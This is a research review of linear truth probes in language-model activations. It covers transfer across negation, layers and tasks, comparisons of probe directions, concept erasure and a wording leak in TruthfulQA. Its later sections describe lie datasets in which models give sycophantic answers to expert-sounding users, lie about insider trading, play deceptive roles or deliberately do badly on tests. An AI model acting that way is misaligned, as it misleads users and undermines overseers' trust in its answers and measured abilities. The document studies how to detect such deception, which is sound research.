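Transfer was worse in the 7-billion-parameter model, where activations for the number comparisons grouped by superficial features such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated cleanly, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A feature that tracks whether the first number is bigger would produce this pattern, because a bigger first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. In the 70-billion-parameter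 model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

Marks and Tegmark also found that probes transferred better after training on a dataset together with its opposite, so that a feature correlated with truth in one half had the reverse correlation in the other. Adding negated city statements helped mostly on negated Spanish statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved average accuracy on the other datasets, which look nothing like either.

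### Statements with "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the first truth probes, a small neural network, on activations from statements without a "not". It did well on topics it had never seen. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the test statements and flipped the labels, accuracy fell by roughly 20%. They concluded that the probe had learned something that correlated with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

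Negated statements help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Paris is closely associated with France but not with Egypt. Pairing Paris with France makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false, as in "The city of Paris is not in France". A probe that only measured association would therefore get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong.

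Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the model has both a general truth direction and one that flips with negation. They wrote the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the "polarity-sensitive" direction. True affirmative statements lie further along t_P than false ones, and negation reverses this order. Both vectors come from a least-squares fit of the formula to the actual activations.

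For example, let μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A researcher with only the affirmative statements computes the difference of means, (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), and uses it as the truth direction.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (2, 4) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in Egypt | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −10 | −1 |
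| Paris is not in Egypt | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −6 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 6 | −1 |

The affirmative direction ranks the two affirmative statements correctly and the two negated ones backwards, while t_G gets all four right. The second number in each activation is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so t_P tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not", rather than whether the sentence itself is true. This could reflect an association between the names, or a judgement of the core claim that ignores the "not".

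The formula also implies when the affirmative direction will fail. Its score for true negated statements minus its score for false ones is

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

In the example this is 4 × (1 − 4) = −12, which matches the gap between −6 and 6. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe transfers to negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks them backwards, and if the two are equally long, its scores don't separate true negated statements from false ones.

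Bürger and colleagues tested the idea mainly on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using six topics in affirmative and negated form. They held out one topic at a time and classified its statements with a method based on t_G. Accuracy averaged 94%, but logistic regression trained on the same mix of affirmative and negated statements did just as well. Including negated statements in the training data was apparently enough to reach this accuracy on new topics, and the two-direction formula mostly explains why.

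Their method had a larger advantage on data less like the training data. It classified 75% of sentences joined with "and" or "or" correctly, against 70% for logistic regression, though it had not trained on such sentences. They also used 52 role-play scenarios, half of which gave the model a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. From the model's replies they took 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths. In the first version of the paper, their method classified 95% of these correctly, against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for consistency search. Bürger and colleagues later reported 94%. These replies are very different from statements like "Indium has the symbol As", but the test is small, with about a hundred replies from one model.

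They also removed t_G and t_P from the activations and trained new probes. A probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the activations contained other features correlated with truth. But a direction learned from these activations, using affirmative and negated statements, no longer transferred. The city features are an example of a correlate that a transfer test can distinguish from truthfulness.

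### Which layer

Bürger and colleagues studied only the twelfth layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related 32-layer model, and repeated the main tests on three other models. They used nine tasks that take different amounts of work to check.

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
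| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
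| F5 | Count for two countries over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

A probe trained on F0 was almost perfect on new F0 statements from the fourth layer on, so F0 results alone could not show which later layers were better. From layer 4 to layer 10, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 on F1, meaning it scored nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, it worked well on negated statements too.

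Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 each had about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G was ahead and t_P was fading. These shares should be roughly proportional to the squared lengths |t_P|² and |t_G|², so the formula predicts what they saw: reversed scores while t_P is longer, and correct ones once t_G is longer. (The match is only approximate, because the formula holds exactly for a difference of means and Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression.)

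Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were then at right angles, and finally they aligned.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions described by Bürger and colleagues are a passing stage in the model's processing rather than a universal structure. That seems right, but it supports the general direction, t_G, because t_G is the one that persists. For simple facts, a probe from a middle or late layer tracks the truth of the whole sentence, while a probe from an early layer may track something quite different and still be just as accurate on the dataset it was trained on.

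The choice of layer may also explain part of a result from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, in eight Llama models. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, on four in the 13-billion LLaMA-2 and 8-billion Llama 3.1 models, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the failure on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the models rather than the probes. But they used only one layer in each model. In the 8-billion models it was layer 12 or 13, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so mixed results across topics would be expected. The weaker models may lack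 a consistent direction, or they may form it in a later layer.

As a control, Bao and colleagues also replaced Llama-3.1-8B's learned weights with random ones and trained the same probes on its activations for statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the structure comes from the model's training and not from the probe.

### More steps

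At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' F0 probe worked well on negated and joined statements (F1 and F2) and much less well on the counting tasks F4 and F5. It did better on F3 than on those two, but F3 needs no real counting, because "exactly 2" of two cities means both.

Training on something closer to the target didn't help much. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, barely above guessing, while a probe trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. The difficulty came more from having to count than from the length of the list. Even probes trained and tested on the same kind of list dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8 when the list grew from two cities to three, but they did hardly any worse on lists of four and five. Results were similar for arithmetic. A probe trained on single operations did well on new single operations, worse on two operations and worse again on three, and a probe trained on two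 operations scored below 0.65 on three.

The probes may score near 0.5 on the harder arithmetic because the model hasn't worked out whether, for example, (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13 by the time it reaches the full stop. In that case, even a perfect probe for what the model believes would score near 0.5. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so this explanation remains open for the harder arithmetic. It can't fully explain the counting results, because the F4 probe's score of 0.82 shows that the activations contained usable information about the label that the F3 probe missed. It is unclear whether that information was truth or a correlate specific to counting sentences. Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that statements get longer as these tasks get harder.

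Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly good. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums like 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three factual retrieval tasks, F0 to F2. Like Marks and Tegmark's transfer from numbers to Spanish, this result is hard to explain by any feature of the wording.

### Asking the model to judge

In all these tests the model just reads the statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it, then took the activation at the end. For the factual retrieval tasks, the resulting directions were almost at right angles to the ones from bare statements, but different wordings of the question gave directions very similar to one another.

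A probe trained on bare statements was unreliable when the question was included. Its performance collapsed at particular layers on F0 and F1, and was poor throughout on F3 to F5. Training and testing probes with the question in place improved transfer from arithmetic to the factual tasks. For probes trained on one operation, the average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on two operations, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. The counting tasks remained difficult.

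The effect needed both the question and the answer cue. With the question but no "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." but keeping "Answer:" shifted the directions somewhat, but transfer between tasks was similar to that for bare statements. A likely reason is that a model about to answer the question has already reached its verdict by the last token, and it represents "yes" similarly whether the statement is about a city or a sum. In that case the probe detects the model's judgement of the statement, which is closer to belief than to truth and may be absent when the model isn't asked for it.

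### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues took probes trained on plain factual statements and applied them to question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the probes on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, using one right and one wrong answer per question. They also used trivia questions from TriviaQA, sampling 20 answers per question from the model. The probes did better than chance on both, and on MMLU they had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU. When the prompt began with five worked examples, it made almost no difference whether three of them were wrong, so the probes seem to have responded to the final answer and not to the general quality of the text.

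On TriviaQA, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. Bao and colleagues kept the 80% that the probe rated more likely true than false, and 64% of those were correct. So out of every 100 answers, the probe removed about 16 of the 45 wrong ones and 4 of the 55 right ones. This is better than chance, but most of the wrong answers remained.

Azizian and colleagues found much weaker transfer between topics. They had three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, of which three covered general knowledge or trivia, one reading comprehension, one biology and two arithmetic word problems. A language model marked each answer against the answer key. They then trained a probe on each dataset to predict the mark from the activation at the end of the answer, and tested it on the other six. The general-knowledge probes worked on one another's datasets. In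 most other pairings, the probe did much worse than on its own dataset, and transfer between biology or mathematics and the other subjects was especially poor.

Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, which they call "near-orthogonal". That is too strong, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and a value such as 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap.

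They also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 numbers as possible. For most pairs of datasets, the probes shared fewer than 15% of their chosen numbers, though those for the two closest trivia datasets shared more than 30%. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because when several numbers carry the same information, which one a sparse probe uses is more or less arbitrary.

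Training on several datasets together gives stronger evidence. A probe trained on six of the datasets still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate directions and a more flexible system of 16 small networks also did much worse. With the usual cut-off, probes trained on six datasets classified 34% of the wrong answers in the seventh and only 52% of the right ones as correct, so they would not be a reliable check on a model in a new domain.

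Other groups have found the same divide between similar and dissimilar tasks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual retrieval, but not between tasks that need different skills. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report a similar result. They computed a direction from 50 science exam questions and used it to choose among multiple-choice answers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this beat choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability by 20 percentage points in biology and 14 in world history. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the science direction gained only 5 points, while a direction computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions gained over 41.

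The science direction also did 11 points worse than the model's probabilities on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural continuation of a passage. A natural continuation needn't be true, so a truth direction shouldn't track naturalness. The lower score is therefore closer to a success for a truth direction, though Armstrong and colleagues count it as a failure of transfer.

How well a truth probe generalizes can depend as much on format as on topic. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. When Armstrong and colleagues used their science direction to choose among free-form TriviaQA answers the model had written, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Perfect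 choices would have given 46.7%.

### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as successful transfer. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5, while Azizian and colleagues compare each probe with one trained on the target dataset. If a probe scores 0.70 on a dataset where a probe trained on that dataset scores 0.85, it has transferred successfully by Bao and colleagues' standard but not by Azizian and colleagues'.

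A more important difference is who produced the falsehoods. In datasets like the city statements, a researcher wrote them, and the model can usually recognise them as false. When a model answers questions as well as it can, its mistakes are mostly the best answers it has, so a perfect belief probe gives them high scores, just as it does correct answers. The probe would therefore score close to 0.5 at telling the two apart on every task. A probe trained to predict which answers are correct has to use something other than belief, perhaps signs that the question was hard or that the model was unsure. Those signs could easily differ between a word problem and a question about proteins, which would produce the isolated clusters that Azizian and colleagues found.

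Bao and colleagues also used the model's own answers in their TriviaQA test, but they sampled 20 per question with some randomness. The model would probably have ranked some of the wrong answers below another answer, and a belief probe could detect those. This would be consistent with a probe that works but misses most errors.

The choice of layer matters a lot for statements but seems to matter less for answers. Azizian and colleagues mainly used the last layer, just before the model predicts the next token, but got similar results three-quarters of the way through the model. For statements, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) adds to the evidence against using early layers. Across four models, the truth directions with and without added context were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers.

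Training probes on more varied data helps, though it is not clear how much variety is needed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single task failed on others, and training on more datasets improved transfer. Azizian and colleagues' six datasets may have been too few to cancel out the features specific to each one.

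A probe that works on many tasks doesn't necessarily detect a single property. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did almost as well on each as that dataset's own probe. The sum of the seven separate probes worked about as well, so the single probe may have been a combination of seven narrow ones. Only success on a dataset left out of training is evidence of a shared property. Failure on such a dataset is inconclusive because, as Ying and colleagues argue, a general direction may exist that the training data didn't lead the probe to.

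### What successful transfer rules out

If a probe trained on number comparisons also works on statements about Spanish words, that rules out any explanation tied to number words. If it still works when "not" is added, that rules out association between names. It is also evidence against likelihood, since the false ending is often the more likely one in negated sentences. So for simple factual statements and a middle or late layer, the remaining explanations are fairly abstract.

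A probe that transfers to new topics and tasks could still be tracking one of several properties other than truth. For cities, sums and Spanish vocabulary, what is true is also what most people believe, what the model can recall and what it would confirm if asked. A probe for any of these would have transferred to the same topics and tasks. Bao and colleagues, whose results are among the most favourable, think their probes are probably capturing an overlap between fact and widely accepted human belief.

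## Is there one truth direction or many?

Failed transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction. To reconcile the conflicting results, Ying and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions that work for all kinds of statement, alongside others that work for several kinds or only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

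In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a language model might learn to tell true statements from false ones even though it is trained only to predict text. They suppose that falsehoods cluster, so a page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can then predict the second one better.

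Their evidence for clustering comes from news articles in which annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. Pairs of false events in the same article were about twice as common as expected by chance. This is weak support because the labels record how an article presents an event. For example, when an article accurately reports that an attack did not take place, the attack counts as a false event.

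The rest of the argument uses a very small model. Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both answers are right, and otherwise both are random. Suppose the model has memorised the right answers. If it can also tell which kind of example it is reading, and there are many possible answers, it saves on average

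H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second answer. That is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, but training still rewards it.

The trained model distinguishes true pairs from false ones by subtracting the answer it reads from the answer it has stored for the subject. If the two match, they cancel, and the activation is shorter than it would be for a false pair. The next step in the network rescales every activation to a standard length, which magnifies whatever is left in the short ones. This makes the model more confident in its second answer after a true pair and makes true and false pairs linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could separate them in this model without the rescaling.

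A version of the model that learned all its weights, with ρ = 0.99, memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and the truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on real sentences went through the same two phases. As the clustering idea predicts, Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, gave the correct ending of a sentence a lower probability after false sentences than after true ones.

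In this account, "true" means matching the answer that the training text usually gives, so a direction that arose this way would score a widespread misconception as true. The experiments on real sentences used one relation at a time, such as where people work. They give a reason to expect a linear signal for each relation, but they don't show that different relations share the same signal.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

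Ying and colleagues looked for a shared signal in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five types of statement.

| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
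| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong." | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is wrong." |

For the first four types, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims, then made a false version of each by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. After filtering by hand, the researchers had about 600 true and 600 false claims of each of these types. For the ethical type, they adapted 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

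They also built two sets of lies. The first is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the model multiple-choice science and math questions and recorded its answers as its default beliefs. Then they asked again, with a user who claims expertise (for instance, a physics professor at Stanford) and names an answer. If the professor names (D) and the model switches from (A) to (D), that counts as a sycophantic lie. In the matching honest example, the same professor names (A) and the model answers (A). The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement, but it could do so by detecting a conflict between the user's answer and the model's own, which is present only in the lies.

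In the second set, true and false statements follow Zou and colleagues' instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label the false statements honest and the true ones lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying. They took the other three sets from earlier work. In these, a model lies about insider trading, plays a deceptive role or deliberately does badly on a test.

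Probes trained and tested on the same set all had an AUROC above 0.95. A probe trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. These figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and fitting method that gave the best transfer between these types. On the two new sets of lies, the same probes scored only about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on one set.

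The labels are reversed in the expectation-inverted set, so a probe that tracked literal truth whatever the prompt would have an AUROC of 0 there. The probes scored about 0.55, which means they hardly separated true from false statements under the dishonest instruction. A probe trained on this set learned to score falsehoods high, and its AUROC on the ordinary statements was about 0.28. That is well below chance but well above 0, so something connected with literal truth carried over, along with much else.

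Negation might also explain the good transfer among the five types. Gemini often made a claim false by adding "not", so negation correlates with falsehood in four of the five sets, and a probe that learned this pattern in one set could use it in another. The ethical set was not built this way, so transfer between it and the others is better evidence for a shared truth direction.

Fiction raises a different problem. "Peter Pan can fly" is not a fact about the world in the way that the number of human chromosomes is, because Peter Pan doesn't exist. But both statements match what usually appears in the training text, as Ravfogel and colleagues' account would predict. A defender of the truth interpretation can reply that the model represents the sentence as a claim about the story, and that this claim is true. Transfer between factual and fictional statements therefore can't settle which interpretation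 is right.

### Comparing directions by their scores

Azizian and colleagues based their case for separate truth directions partly on low cosine similarities between probes. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure because it weights every dimension equally. The activations they studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 200, so two probes can have very different weights in the other dimensions and still give almost the same scores.

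They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each entry of the activations varies and how the entries vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the square roots are the standard deviations of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same examples, which is the statistic that Campbell and Fiske used for convergent validity.

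Suppose activations have two independent entries, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1.

| Probe a | Probe b | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |

The probes in the first row are at right angles, but the activation's first entry dominates both scores, so they nearly always agree. For example, they score the activation (10, 1) as 11 and 9. The probes in the second row point in almost the same direction, but their small weights on the first entry have opposite signs, and that entry varies so much that their scores are uncorrelated.

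Ying and colleagues trained probes on different datasets and tested whether the similarity between two probes predicted how well one would transfer to the other's dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine between the probes accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain the close fit. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. If the scores in each class are bell-shaped and the classes are equally large, then

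AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the second formula assumes that the target dataset's own probe separates its classes very well. At s = 0 the values are 0.5 and 0, at s = 1 they are 0.76 and 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, and the flattening largely cancels, so AUROC plotted against the cosine is almost a straight line. The fit was worse (R² = 0.79) when difference-of-means probes replaced logistic regression.

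The relation held across three models and several layers, with R² above 0.93 each time. It also held for probes of gender, sentiment and topic, so it is a general property of linear classification and is not specific to truth. It cannot predict transfer to a task without labels, because computing the cosine requires a probe trained on the target data. It does show that low ordinary cosines are poor evidence that a model has separate truth directions. This does not affect the findings of Azizian and colleagues, who measured poor transfer directly.

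### Removing directions

If directions of different generality coexist, it should be possible to remove some and find the others. Ying and colleagues did this with two existing techniques. One is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed for removing information such as gender from a model's representations. It trains a probe w, scaled to length 1, and deletes each activation's component along it:

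h′ = h − (w · h)w

It then trains a new probe on what remains, deletes that component too, and repeats until no probe does better than chance. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

The other is LEACE, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that covaries with the label and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, this comes to

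h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference of means and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds. LEACE uses w to measure how much of the property an activation has, and subtracts that much of δ.

The earlier toy model shows how much the two methods can differ. It stores truth along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), and the best probe for truth is (1, −1).

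| Statement | Activation | After one nullspace projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3, 3) |
| True, neutral | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| True, informal | (−2, −3) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (−3, −3) |
| False, formal | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 3) |
| False, neutral | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| False, informal | (−4, −3) | (−3.5, −3.5) | (−3, −3) |

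LEACE leaves only formality, so each true statement has the same representation as its false partner. Nullspace projection leaves some information about truth, because the best probe did not point along the direction in which the model stores truth. A second probe, along (1, 1), still ranks true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.67. The procedure has found two "truth directions" at right angles in a model that stores truth along only one. Similarly, in real word representations, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues needed 35 rounds of nullspace projection to reduce a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49%.

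Ying and colleagues used nullspace projection in stages, a method they call stratified. They trained a probe on all their domains together, removed its direction and repeated this until they had five general directions. They then did the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. Finally, they trained probes on single domains after removing all the shared directions. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% (logical) to 100% (insider trading). Most of the single-domain directions worked on their own domain and were near chance on the others.

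This shows that both general and narrow directions exist, but the toy model suggests that five general directions may not be five kinds of truth. The narrow directions are even harder to interpret. A direction that separates true from false only for fictional claims may encode a special kind of truth, but it would produce the same separation if it encoded a quirk of how Gemini falsified the stories.

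Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase the direction for one truth type, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, but this is uninformative because, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a retrained linear probe must score 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit LEACE. Probes for the other types still did perfectly on their own data but now transferred to some domains and failed on others. Where they failed depended on both the type erased and the type used for training. Ying and colleagues conclude that the types share overlapping sets of directions, mostly in groups of three to six domains. Overlapping sets do explain the uneven failures better than a single direction shared by all domains. The group sizes are less certain because they come from a model in which each shared direction adds a fixed amount to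 AUROC.

### Sycophancy in base and chat models

A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to act as an assistant. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in both base models, compared with 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In two pairs of Qwen models, the difference appeared only when they constrained the probes' weights much more strongly. They suggest that the extra training moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. However, the comparison doesn't show that the change in representation causes the behaviour.

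*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better transfer between sycophancy and falsehood in chat models. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts classified plain statements as true or false with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, smaller one. Pandey argues that full probes like Ying and colleagues' overfit to one task, while difference-of-means directions capture what the tasks share. But Pandey's appendix describes the probes that transferred as logistic regression on the full activations, so this can't fully explain the difference.

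The two experiments also measured different things. Pandey used the activation at the end of the prompt, just after a user had given a right or wrong answer to a trivia question. A probe for false statements ought to transfer there, because a wrong answer is a false statement. Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the model's own reply, and used only cases in which the model had given in to the user. A model could easily represent the user's mistake in one way and its own agreement in another.

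Pandey also found that a model can reuse the same attention heads for different directions. The heads most involved in sycophancy about facts overlapped with those involved in agreeing with opinions, where nobody is right or wrong. But the direction for opinions was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors.

### A general direction or a sum of narrow ones

Ying and colleagues' joint probe may be a sum of narrow probes, as may the probe that Azizian and colleagues trained on all their datasets. Suppose a model has three unrelated features, each of which is 1 for truths and −1 for falsehoods in its own domain and 0 everywhere else. Their sum classifies all three domains perfectly, but it gives every statement in a fourth domain a score of 0, for an AUROC of 0.5. Ying and colleagues report the joint probe's success only on domains it was trained on, so they had no left-out domain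 on which to distinguish such a sum from a shared feature.

They raise a version of this objection themselves. Steering a smaller model along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering it along most of the narrow directions increased that preference. They suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect what the model says.

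A probe trained on one of the five truth types also works on the other four, so the types must share something, at least in the layer examined. Poulis and colleagues found that probes could detect the truth of simple factual statements in early or middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic statements only in much later ones. The best layer for one kind of truth may therefore be too early for another.

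There is no comparable evidence for extending the shared direction to the two sets of lies, and the expectation-inverted set is a reason not to call the joint probe's direction "truth". To do well everywhere, the probe has to score true statements above false ones in most of the data and below them after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction for the truth of the statement could not do this. The probe's direction could instead be the sum of an ordinary truth feature and another that matters only under that instruction, or it could be a single feature for whether a statement is what the listener has been led to expect.

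## Does the direction read wording or likelihood?

The direction might track how a statement is worded or how probable its words are, rather than whether it is true. Both are properties of the text that researchers can measure without looking at the model's activations, which makes them easier to test than belief.

### How true answers are worded

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses questions that invite a misconception, so the truthful answer is often a denial, such as "No" or "Nothing happens".

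A different flaw in the first multiple-choice version was that many of the wrong options paraphrased one another. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja used two rules that ignore the question: reject any answer that would make another option true, and pick the odd one out. In theory these rules choose correctly 79.6% of the time, versus 22.4% for random guessing. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the creators took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the flaw. The higher scores are weak evidence of this, because guessing between two options already gives 50%.

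The new version has a flaw of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, computed six features of each answer in its 790 pairs:

- the number of negation words
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the share of hedges such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the variety of words

A logistic regression given these features but not the question classified 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and 0 false ones.

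The AUROC of the six features varies widely across other benchmarks. It is 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones, because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. It is 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark of the same kind, but only 0.578 on the fact-checking set FEVER and 0.542 on the science questions in OpenBookQA.

### A cleaned set of 476 pairs

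Namjoo and colleagues also wrote a procedure, Audit-Prune, that removes the pairs most responsible for the leak. It gives pair i the score

bᵢ = Σ |βf| × |Δzᵢf|

Here Δzᵢf is the true answer's value on feature f minus the false answer's, in standard deviations, and βf is that feature's weight in the logistic regression. The sum includes only features for which the pair's true-minus-false difference has the same sign as the dataset's overall difference.

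Suppose the only two features are negation, with a weight of 0.9, and length, with a weight of 0.1, and true answers are on average higher on both. A pair whose true answer is higher by 2 on negation and 0.5 on length scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. If the false answer is higher by 2 on negation instead, that gap doesn't count and the pair scores 0.05. The procedure removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the regression and repeats until the AUROC is below a chosen limit. It then restores any pairs that don't push the AUROC back over the limit.

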